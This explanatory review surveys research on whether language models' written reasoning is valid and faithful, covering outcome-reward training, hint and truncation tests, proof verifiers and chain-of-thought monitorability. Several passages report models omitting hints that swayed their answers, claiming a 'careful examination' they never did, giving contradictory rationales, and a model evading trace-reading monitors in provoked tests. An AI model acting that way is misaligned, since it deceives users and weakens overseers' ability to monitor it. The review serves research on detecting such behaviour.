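In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students with competition experience grade the reasoning of much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both trained with outcome rewards. The models produced solutions to 146 competition problems that had definite answers, and each judgement went through three rounds of review. The models got 117 answers right (80.1%), but only 58 solutions had sound reasoning (39.7%), so slightly more than half of the correct answers came with a flawed solution.

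None of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning, compared with 54% for a Chinese preliminary contest and 58% for problems from an online forum. The graders looked for errors such as generalising from a few examples, assuming the conclusion, and mishandling inequalities. Olympiad problems often ask for every solution to an equation, and finding the solutions can be easy while proving that there are no others is very hard. Many of the flawed solutions may have lacked that proof. The study did not compare these models with versions trained differently, so it can't show that outcome rewards caused the flaws.

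Other measurements vary widely. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) automatically scored solutions from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and classed an average of 55.4% of their correct GSM8K answers as flawed. That is hard to reconcile with the one or two in 50 that Wei and colleagues found by hand, or with the very low rates on MATH-500. The paper counts any solution that scores below 0.8 as flawed, so the figure depends on that threshold. The shortcut rates that Ren and colleagues reported for frontier models are also rough estimates.

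A correct answer seems to be fairly good evidence of sound reasoning when the problem is routine for the model and the answer is hard to guess. It is much weaker evidence on olympiad problems, where finding the answer may be easier than justifying it.

### Do outcome rewards still improve reasoning?

There is a good argument that rewarding only the answer also encourages valid rationales. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) assume that valid rationales reach the right answer more often than invalid ones. They prove that, under this assumption, valid rationales in large groups of attempts have a positive advantage on average and invalid ones have a negative advantage.

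For example, suppose 30% of a model's rationales are valid, and that valid ones reach the right answer 90% of the time and invalid ones 20%. The mean reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, and the standard deviation is about 0.49. The average advantage is (0.9 − 0.41) / 0.49 = +1.0 for valid rationales and (0.2 − 0.41) / 0.49 = −0.43 for invalid ones. Training therefore favours valid reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. But about a third of the correct answers still come from invalid rationales, and those rationales get the same advantage of +1.2 as valid ones that reach the right answer.

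The argument depends on the gap between 90% and 20%. Wen and colleagues expect it to widen during training, as reasoning improves and lucky coincidences become rarer. It could also narrow, because training favours whichever invalid rationales happen to succeed. If a model found a shortcut that worked 90% of the time, valid reasoning would have no advantage over it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail and that training may then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

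Their experiments address a long-running dispute about what training with outcome rewards does. A model trained this way usually beats its base model when each gets one attempt, but the base model often catches up when each gets hundreds of attempts and needs only one success. Some researchers concluded that training only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's successes were luck, which is plausible for AIME problems because their answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

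The researchers therefore counted an attempt as successful only if its answer was correct and another model accepted its reasoning. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the trained 32-billion-parameter model then stayed ahead of its base model even when each had 1,024 attempts. The difference was less clear on easier problems, and the trained model did no better on Minerva, which includes many physics questions. The model that judged the reasoning had 8 billion parameters and could make mistakes, although the researchers ran it several times on each solution and checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

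They also ran the training themselves and found that the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose steadily. After 180 steps, the model answered nearly all the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flaws. *FAPO* (2025) also found that flawed solutions with correct answers persisted throughout training. The paper suggests that these solutions help at first, when the model can't yet produce fully correct ones, and may hold it back later.

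Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, reached a less favourable result with smaller models. In their main experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle and mathematical task. They cut its reasoning short at different points to see whether the answer changed, and tested whether another model could reach the same answer from the reasoning alone. Outcome rewards improved accuracy, but after training the answer depended less on the reasoning in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the reasoning was less self-contained in 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

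On the tasks where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. The model apparently didn't need written steps on those tasks, so the reward did little to improve the steps it wrote. This may explain much of the difference from Wen and colleagues' results, since AIME problems usually need long calculations. The two studies also measured different things, because reasoning can be self-contained and still include a false step.

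Yu and colleagues found that they could remedy this by training the model on a small set of good traces before reinforcement learning, or by adding rewards for the two properties they had measured. The second method matched the accuracy of outcome rewards alone. Rewarding individual steps is another option, but it can cause other problems. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a 0.5-billion-parameter model made mistakes in derivations and arithmetic when only its answers were rewarded, and often contradicted itself when only its steps were rewarded. Mixing the two rewards produced fewer catastrophic errors.

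## Whether the written reasoning reflects how the answer was reached

A valid proof establishes its conclusion however it was found, even if a model wrote it after already reaching the answer. But someone who wants to predict whether a model will solve the next problem, or to tell whether its program solves the task or only returns the outputs needed to pass the tests, needs to know what the model did. For these purposes, it matters whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

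Validity is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness. An invalid trace can also accompany a sound calculation. Suppose a model solves the pencil problem by writing "3 × 12 = 38, 15 × 2 = 30, 38 − 30 = 6". The last equation is false, since 38 − 30 is 8, but 6 is the right answer. The model may have had the correct 36 in its internal state but written 38. Puduppully and colleagues similarly say that their invalid traces on artificial word problems don't rule out useful reasoning inside the model.

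Researchers have no independent record of a large model's reasoning to compare with its written reasoning, so they usually change the written reasoning or the question and see what happens to the answer.

### Cutting and altering the trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of its traces were only three to six sentences long. The researchers cut each trace off after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on, and each time made the model answer immediately. If removing most of a trace did not change the answer, the missing part probably had no influence on it.

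They also planted mistakes in the model's written reasoning, and in one problem the text clearly affected the answer. In that problem, 30% of a population own a TV, 24% of those people own at least four, and the question is what share of the population owns at least four. The model had correctly multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

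To compare tasks, they plotted how often the answer from an altered trace matched the original answer, and used the area above the curve as a score. A score of 0 means the alterations never changed the answer, and a higher score means the answer depended more on the trace.

| Task | Score when cut short | Score with a planted mistake | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
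| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

AQuA is the set of algebra problems that Ling and colleagues collected in 2017. On these problems, writing a trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on the three sets of science questions.

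Dependence on the trace also varied with model size. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. In a separate experiment with sums of 2 to 16 numbers, larger models depended less on their working, and models of every size depended less on it when the sums were easier. These models are now old, but the pattern suggests that a stronger model may write out working that it doesn't need to solve the problem.

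LogiQA fits this pattern less well. The trace often changed the answer there but barely improved accuracy, so a model's answer can depend on the trace without being much more likely to be correct.

These tests can show that the text affects the answer, but not that it does so through its ordinary meaning. Lanham and colleagues partly addressed this by having a model reword the reasoning. Accuracy stayed about the same, which is evidence that the exact phrasing doesn't carry hidden information.

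Planting a mistake can also make a trace look irrelevant when it isn't, because the answer stays the same if the model notices the mistake and corrects it. This is a bigger problem with today's reasoning models, which often check their own work. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a version of the test that deletes everything after the corrupted step, which gives the model less opportunity to correct it.

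### Planting a hint

Another approach is to give the model a hint that could influence its answer and check whether it mentions the hint in its trace. The number in brackets after the pencil problem was a simple example. Researchers ask a question with and without the hint, keep the cases where the hint changed the answer, and count how often the model acknowledges it in the trace.

Chen, Benton and colleagues ran the best-known version of this test in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hint, including a suggestion from the user, a visual pattern and an answer placed in metadata. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace can still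 omit what influenced the answer. Training with outcome rewards modestly increased how often traces mentioned the hint, but the improvement then levelled off.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and varied more with developer and training method than with size. When a hint appealed to consistency, the models acknowledged it only 35.5% of the time.

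Such percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and for suggestions from the user, the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. A simple keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the raw traces but only about 28.6% of the final write-ups, so someone who reads only the write-ups could miss most of them.

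Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can list everything that influenced a large network. They ran the hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the traces counted as unfaithful. When they replaced those traces with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in as many as 60% in one. Many traces that never mentioned the hint therefore still influenced the answer.

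They also sampled many traces for each question. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time, while the other two did so less than 50% of the time. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or a visual mark.

Their objection is a good reason not to treat every omission as a false account. But a user normally reads only one trace, so it doesn't help them that another attempt would have mentioned the hint. A trace can also give the wrong reason for an answer even when it influenced that answer.

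The hint test is also a poor guide to long derivations. A hint gives the model an answer it can use without working it out, but a model doing a hard calculation usually has no such shortcut. Programming may be closer to the hint test, because a model that can see the test file can often see the expected outputs.

### Shortcuts in Putnam problems

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything in the prompts. After excluding problems whose answers were easy to guess, the team used 215 problems from the Putnam, a very difficult mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. They tested a reasoning model and an ordinary model from each of three developers, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

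The researchers kept only the solutions with correct answers. An automatic grader identified the steps that the stated argument depended on, and another assessed each of those steps using eight yes-or-no questions. The researchers then read every solution flagged as containing a clearly illogical step that the model had not acknowledged.

One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers a, b and c. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode off, found that n = 1 works. For n = 2 it tried a = 1 and b = 2, which would require c² to be 3.5. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The answer, n = 1, is correct, but the written solution contains no such examination beyond the one failed attempt at n = 2.

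In all three pairs, the reasoning model took fewer shortcuts than the ordinary one. When models retried problems with a confirmed shortcut, 65% of the new solutions also contained one, compared with a baseline of 18.8%. Shortcuts also appeared on the 2024 exam, which was held after the models' training data ended, so memorised answers can't fully explain them. The researchers treat their rates as a lower bound because the sample was small.

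It is harder to decide whether these solutions are unfaithful as well as invalid. If Claude did jump from one failed attempt to a general conclusion, the trace records that jump accurately, and only the claim of a careful examination is false. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that the strongest models labelled the same steps illogical when asked about them in a separate conversation. This is some evidence of unfaithfulness, but people also spot mistakes on rereading that they missed while writing.

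Their other experiment gives clearer evidence of unfaithfulness, though it concerns factual questions rather than mathematics. They asked models whether one thing was larger, later or further south than another, and also asked the same question with the two things swapped. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, said that an Indian river was not south of an Argentine salt flat because they lie in different hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it usually said no again, this time arguing that places on different continents could not be compared that way. Under strict criteria, the share of question pairs with such contradictions ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. Each argument looks reasonable on its own, so a reader would need to see both to notice the contradiction.

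### Tying a rationale to a verifier's verdict

If a program can check a claim, it might be possible to train a model so that its rationale reflects the result of the check. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, tried this with models no larger than GPT-2. Each training example contained a problem, a rationale and a short claim, such as "Lean accepts this proof". A verifier supplied the correct label. The researchers averaged the model's internal states over the words of the rationale, and trained the model so that a simple classifier could predict the label from that average.

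They then checked the result in several stages, each more demanding than the last:

1. Can the classifier recover the verifier's label from the internal states? If so, the label is decodable.
2. If the researchers swap in a different rationale, does the classifier's prediction change to match it?
3. If they replace the internal states with those from another rationale, does the model's own claim change? If so, the states have a causal influence on the claim.
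4. Is the explanation that the model writes actually about the problem?

In the early stages, the classifier labelled every simple Lean proof correctly, compared with about half without the extra training. The researchers then paired correct proofs with rationales for faulty ones, and faulty proofs with rationales for correct ones. The classifier followed the rationale every time, even though Lean's verdict was the opposite. However, the researchers had drawn the rationales from small pools of stock sentences, with different pools for correct and faulty proofs. The classifier could therefore have learned to recognise the wording without any information about whether the proof worked.

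An artificial task provided causal evidence. Replacing the internal states in the model's first layer changed its claim in 73% to 89% of cases when the model had received the extra training, and in 31% when it had not.

The models failed when they had to explain programs. With 12 claims per program, on matters such as running time and the type of algorithm, the classifier recovered 98.6% of the labels. In a follow-up, GPT-2 correctly labelled a sorting program's running time as proportional to n², but its written explanation was "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass", with a running time proportional to n. The explanations gave the right running time in about 18% of cases, compared with 33% for picking one of the three options at random. Giving the extra training objective 10,000 times the weight didn't help.

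The researchers deliberately trained the models on explanations that didn't match the code, which makes this failure less surprising. The experiment can't show how often ordinary coding assistants misdescribe their programs, but it shows that a model's internal states can contain the right information while its prose is wrong. A successful classifier is therefore not evidence that the explanation is accurate. Ananthula and Kumarappan suggest rewarding the generated text itself when a verifier confirms it.

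### Can a trace be read as thought?

Some researchers expect traces to be most informative on tasks that a model can't do without them. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) state this idea in their title, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. Opaque serial depth provides a theoretical basis, since a calculation too long for the model to do internally has to pass through the text. On this view, traces are most trustworthy in hard mathematics and programming, and the hint experiments exaggerate the problem because the models could answer without reasoning. According to Young's summary, Baker and colleagues add that a trace can be useful without perfectly mirroring the computation. It may be enough for the trace to correlate reliably with the behaviour someone is looking for.

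Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) take the opposite position in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* Kambhampati also co-wrote the study by Puduppully and colleagues, who describe traces as "observations of model behavior" and not direct measurements of the model's internal reasoning. They object to treating a plausible trace as proof of how a model reasoned, though they don't deny that traces can help with monitoring. As an example of the weight people now give to traces, they cite an August 2026 investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR used the raw traces of a large group of agents to report that the agents coordinated and recruited one another for risky experiments. In such cases, investigators can at least compare the traces with the agents' messages and commands.

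The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since both accept that the written reasoning can help a model reach an answer. They disagree about whether it helps because of what the words mean to a human reader. Proof that a task requires written steps doesn't settle this, because the steps could help even if their ordinary meaning had nothing to do with the task. For example, a model could write city names to keep track of balls and cups.

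A better test would be to change the meaning of one step and see whether the rest of the solution changes to match. If a researcher changes 36 to 46 in the pencil problem, a model that uses its working as written should answer 16. If it still answers 6 without correcting the 46, the 6 must have come from somewhere else. If it answers 11, the text affects the answer, but not in the way a reader would expect.

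Researchers could repeat this on problems of increasing difficulty. If traces are most trustworthy where models need them, answers should follow the edits more closely on problems too hard to solve without writing. If the answers stopped following the edits on such problems, or if scrambled steps worked as well as readable ones, the results would favor Kambhampati's side.

Existing results are mixed. In the TV problem, the older chat model followed the altered percentage, and rewording its traces did little harm, which suggests that its answers depended on the content of the written reasoning. Puduppully and colleagues found that scrambled traces also worked, which suggests the opposite, but their small models had been trained on such traces. Neither result shows what a current reasoning model does on a long proof.

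### Monitorability in late 2026

Developers now tend to measure monitorability, a more practical property than faithfulness. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines it as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent is deceiving someone. A trace can omit a great deal and still score well if it lets the monitor predict these properties.

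That study found that models which think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that reasons briefly, and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax". The study also concluded that reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time did not seem to reduce monitorability much. OpenAI has since published much of its test suite so that other developers can report comparable results.

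OpenAI released its newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. The company's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The more detailed system card, which The Stack quotes in *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial" and reports lower monitorability at most output lengths, so shorter traces can't be the whole explanation.

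In tests designed to provoke it, Astra could sometimes evade monitors that read its trace. OpenAI saw no evidence that it concealed reasoning in unrelated text, and suspects that the risk is largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, this supports the view that traces are more reliable on hard problems. OpenAI also reports that Astra misbehaved less than Sol in most of its alignment tests, and wants ways to audit models without relying on the trace. These measurements mainly concern misconduct, so they don't show whether Astra's mathematical working has become less faithful.

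The cause of the decline is unclear. Forkast, a news site, attributes it to "recurrent depth", a design that lets a model do more computation without writing it down. OpenAI's overview doesn't mention this. Such a design would increase opaque serial depth, so the model might need a written trace for fewer hard problems.

Training can also affect traces if the reward system can read them. A model might then learn to write whatever scores well, whether or not it reflects the computation. OpenAI has disclosed that, in some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models, language models grading the transcripts were accidentally able to read the traces. Redwood Research examined OpenAI's evidence that the mistake had not damaged monitorability in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, and its reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

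## Checking reasoning written in ordinary language

An argument's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. Ordinary software can't check an argument written in English, so a person or another language model has to check it. Because experts are slow and expensive, developers have trained models to check individual steps and, more recently, whole proofs.

### Labels for answers and labels for steps

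A trained grader learns from solutions that already have labels. Outcome supervision gives each solution one label, usually based on its final answer, while process supervision labels every step. In the pencil solution with the cancelling errors, a step label would mark the first false product as wrong, but an outcome label would not. Step labels also provide more information about hard problems, where most attempts contain a mistake and the main difficulty is finding it.

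*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on MATH, a set of competition-style problems. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and people labelled steps as positive if they were correct and made progress, neutral if they were correct but made none, and negative otherwise. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

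In nearly all the data, labelling stopped at the first negative step. Both methods therefore give the same information about a correct solution, and for a wrong one the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. To make good use of the labellers' time, the researchers mostly showed them solutions with a wrong answer but a high score from the latest grader.

The generator then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and a grader chose one solution per problem. The process reward model chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. It beat both an outcome-trained grader and a majority vote among the answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions per problem. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the outcome-trained grader and 61.3% for the majority vote.

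The two large graders had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also trained small graders on identical solutions with different labels. The ones trained on step labels still did clearly better. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues had found little difference on school-level problems, which Lightman and colleagues attributed to its having fewer labels. All these scores count right answers, so they don't measure how many of the chosen solutions had valid reasoning.

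The process reward model also missed some errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The solution correctly counted 30 possible exchanges. It then counted five that work, one for each colour, and answered 1/6. This step sounds reasonable, and the model accepted it, but Bob has two balls of the colour Alice moved and can return either, so ten exchanges work and the answer is 1/3.

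### Step labels without people

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found a way to label steps automatically. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a model finish it several times, and compared the answers with the known one. The step's "soft" label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and its "hard" label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. They trained their process reward model on hard labels because this was simpler, and saw little difference with soft ones.

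Suppose a solution to the pencil problem starts with "3 × 12 = 38" and a model finishes it eight times. In six of the continuations, the model subtracts 30 and answers 8. In another it corrects the mistake, and in the last it writes 15 × 2 = 32, a second error that cancels the first. Two of the eight reach the correct answer, 6, so the soft label is 0.25, but the hard label is 1, which marks a false statement as a good step.

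A valid step can also get a label of 0 if it leads to a correct solution that is too difficult for the model to finish. Both labels measure how likely a particular model is to succeed from that point, which is related to, but different from, whether the step is valid.

Extra continuations can make hard labels less accurate. If each continuation from a faulty step has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer, the chance that at least one does is 34% with four continuations and 57% with eight. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they labelled 160 steps by hand. Hard labels were right for 86% of the steps with four continuations and became less accurate with more, while soft labels moved closer to the human judgements.

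The labels were still useful. When a 70-billion-parameter model made 256 attempts at each MATH problem, the grader trained on these labels chose a right answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for a grader trained on outcomes and 39.4% for majority voting. With solutions from DeepSeek-67B, it led both by less than two percentage points.

### Turning step scores into one score

To use a process reward model to choose between solutions, its step scores have to be combined into one score for each solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, which gives the probability that every step is right if errors are independent. Wang and colleagues used the lowest step score as the solution's score.

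Multiplying the step scores penalises long solutions. Ten steps that each score 0.98 have a product of 0.82, while forty such steps have a product of 0.45, about the same as a ten-step solution with nine steps at 0.99 and one very doubtful step at 0.5. The minimum step score separates the last two cases, at 0.98 for the forty-step solution and 0.5 for the doubtful one. However, it rates five steps at 0.6 no worse than one, although the chance that all five are right is only 8%.

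In practice the choice made little difference. Lightman and colleagues scored 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

### Locating the first error

Process reward models of this kind generally failed to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, according to tests by Zheng and colleagues that *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) summarises. They also did worse than ordinary language models instructed to critique a solution step by step.

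A written critique helps when a step requires a long calculation, because the grader can write out its own working instead of scoring the step in a single pass.

Training such a critic may not require step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes TIPS, a method that rewards the critic only for correctly predicting whether a whole solution is right. The critic writes out its reasoning before it predicts, and reasoning that judges the steps accurately should lead to better predictions, so training also improves its judgements of single steps.

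The argument holds only if the outcome depends on whether the steps are valid. If the outcome means the final answer, a grader could earn its reward by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, without finding the faulty line. It would also lose reward for rejecting the pencil solution, where the errors cancel and the final answer is correct.

### Rewriting a trace so that a program can audit it

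Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, give part of the checking to ordinary software. A language model first reads the problem and lists its facts, assumptions and constraints. It doesn't see the solution at this stage, because it might then leave out a constraint that the solution breaks. Next, a model rewrites the reasoning as a series of steps, each of one of four types:

- An "assume" step takes a premise from the problem.
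- A "compute" step gives a formula and the value that results.
- A "deduce" step names the earlier statements it relies on and the rule that connects them, such as "A implies B, and A is true, so B is true".
- A "conclude" step states the final answer.

A program checks that each step relies only on earlier ones, recalculates the formulas, and tests any constraint that can be written as a formula. In the pencil problem, a compute step that gives 3 × 12 as 38 would fail because the program gets 36. A language model judges whatever the program can't, such as whether a deduction follows. The system then sends an error report to the model that wrote the solution, which can try again for up to five rounds.

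The table gives the percentage of problems solved in competition mathematics, robot planning and working out family relationships from a story. Chain-of-Verification is a simpler method in which the model writes questions to check its own draft.

| Model and method | AIME 2025 | Robot planning | Family relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 3.3 | 8.7 | 36.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with VeryTrace | 26.7 | 36.3 | 61.7 |
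| Qwen3-Next Thinking alone | 83.3 | 60.3 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking with Chain-of-Verification | 86.7 | 70.0 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking with VeryTrace | 90.0 | 89.3 | 70.0 |

Llama's large gains are hard to interpret because Qwen3-Next Thinking, a much stronger model, did the translating and the checking. The Qwen rows are a fairer comparison. VeryTrace's lead over the simpler method on AIME is only one problem out of 30. The planning result is more convincing because it rests on 300 trials.

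The software checks seem to matter most where there is something to calculate. Qwen's AIME score fell from 90.0% to 83.3% when a language model's judgement replaced these checks. On problems about family relationships, the program could handle only about 3% of the calculation steps, and VeryTrace had no advantage over the simpler method.

Zhong and colleagues also tested the checker by itself on the school-level part of ProcessBench, a benchmark of errors in mathematical reasoning. The checker accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones. These error rates are quite high for easy problems, and they don't measure whether the checker found the first mistake in a faulty solution.

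The translation is another weak point, because a model may repair a faulty step while rewriting it, and the program then checks an argument that the original model never made. The set of deduction rules is also small. A step that fits none of the named rules is treated as a "direct" deduction, which a language model alone judges. The method currently suits calculations better than proofs, and the researchers list induction, a standard method of proof, among the things they still need to add.

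### Grading whole proofs

Every step in a proof may be true while a necessary case is missing, so a grader has to judge the argument as a whole. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) reports how 11 leading reasoning models did when human graders marked their full solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, one of the most difficult American school contests. Such models already did very well on the AIME, which marks only the answer, but their attempts at rigorous proof still had "substantial limitations".

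In November 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that DeepSeekMath-V2 had fully solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, as judged by mathematical experts. The system has a generator that writes proofs, a verifier that marks them, and a meta-verifier that checks the verifier's criticisms.

The verifier reads a proof, lists its faults and scores it 1, 0.5 or 0. To train it, the researchers collected 17,503 olympiad-style problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and had experts score a sample of them. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the gap between its score and the experts' score.

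The verifier could still give a bad proof the right score but justify it with a fault that wasn't there. The researchers had experts rate the verifier's criticisms, and used these ratings to train a meta-verifier to judge whether the faults were real and whether they justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. After further training, the average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. Because the same meta-verifier was used for both training and evaluation, part of the rise may come from the verifier adapting to the meta-verifier's biases.

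The generator also had to assess its own work. Without special training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find faults. Its new reward was

R = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

The reward for the self-assessment is higher if its score is close to the verifier's and the meta-verifier rates its reasons highly. At best, a correct proof with an accurate self-assessment receives a reward of 1. A proof with a fatal error receives 0.24 if the self-assessment identifies the error and 0 if it rates the proof as correct. A proof with minor errors receives 0.62 if the self-assessment identifies them and at most 0.50 if it rates the proof as perfect.

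As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder for people to find, so Shao and colleagues ran the verifier on each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to check every criticism. A proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed criticisms supported, or 1 if no run found a genuine fault. In the last two rounds of training, these scores replaced human labels entirely. The researchers report that the scores agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks. If both models miss an error, however, the proof can be labeled 1, which trains the next verifier to accept the same error.

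For the hardest problems, the system kept a pool of proofs and repeatedly revised the best ones in response to criticism. It stopped after 16 rounds, or when a proof passed all 64 of its checks. With this method, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, compared with 90 for the best human competitor.

Repeated checks are very effective against errors that the verifier sometimes detects. If it has a 5% chance of detecting a mistake on each reading, and the readings are independent, the mistake survives 64 readings less than 4% of the time. But 64 readings are no better than one if the verifier never detects that kind of mistake. Requiring a proof to pass every reading also rejects some correct proofs. A verifier that wrongly objects to a correct proof in 2% of its readings would pass it 64 times in a row only 27% of the time.

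Some of the published comparisons also use the verifier's scores, including one on 91 school-level problems in which DeepSeekMath-V2 scored higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores are hardly neutral, because DeepSeekMath-V2 was trained to score well on the verifier and the other two models were not. The contest results are better evidence because people marked the proofs.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) uses a similar search but adds a safeguard. It accepts a proof only if at least 60 of 64 checks remain usable and all the usable checks give full marks. A jury of other models then scores the proof independently. Different models may miss different errors, although this is not guaranteed.

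### First Proof

Contest problems have known solutions and often follow familiar patterns. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, instead uses questions that came up in its contributors' own work and keeps the proofs unpublished until after the test. It has held three rounds in 2026.

| | First batch (February) | Second batch (June) | Third batch (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
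| Who ran the AI systems | Participants | The organisers | The organisers |
| Grading | Informal discussion | Two or three expert referees per solution | Two or three expert referees per solution |
| Best result out of 10 | 6, one of them disputed | 6 | 9 |

*First Proof* (2026) introduced the first batch of ten problems as an experiment, not yet a benchmark, partly because its organisers still had to decide how to grade the answers. Anyone could try the problems for a week. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, reported that five of OpenAI's proofs appeared to be correct. Google DeepMind's system Aletheia seemed to have six correct proofs, but experts disagreed about one of them.

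These results do not reliably show what the systems can do without human help. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* reports that the company's staff sometimes suggested strategies to retry, asked for clearer proofs after expert feedback, and for some problems chose the best of a few attempts. Google said that Aletheia had no human intervention, but the organisers could not confirm this.

Checking was harder than they had expected. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Howlett that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The models would overstate published results they cited, or make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation.

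For the second batch, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers ran four systems themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were "harnesses", programs that call several public models and have them check one another's work. Several strong models had failed on all ten problems in preliminary tests, so the set may be harder than a typical sample of research questions.

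Thirty experts refereed the 39 solutions, which were labeled with animal names instead of the systems' names. They rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection. Seven problems received at least one solution in the top two categories. Two more had a solution that might work after substantial repair, and no system made much progress on the remaining problem, which was in metric geometry.

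Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best system solved six problems. The system was a harness from a team at ETH Zurich that used other chatbots to vet and improve ChatGPT's answers. It outperformed ChatGPT without a harness, which suggests that having models check one another can help, though it costs considerably more.

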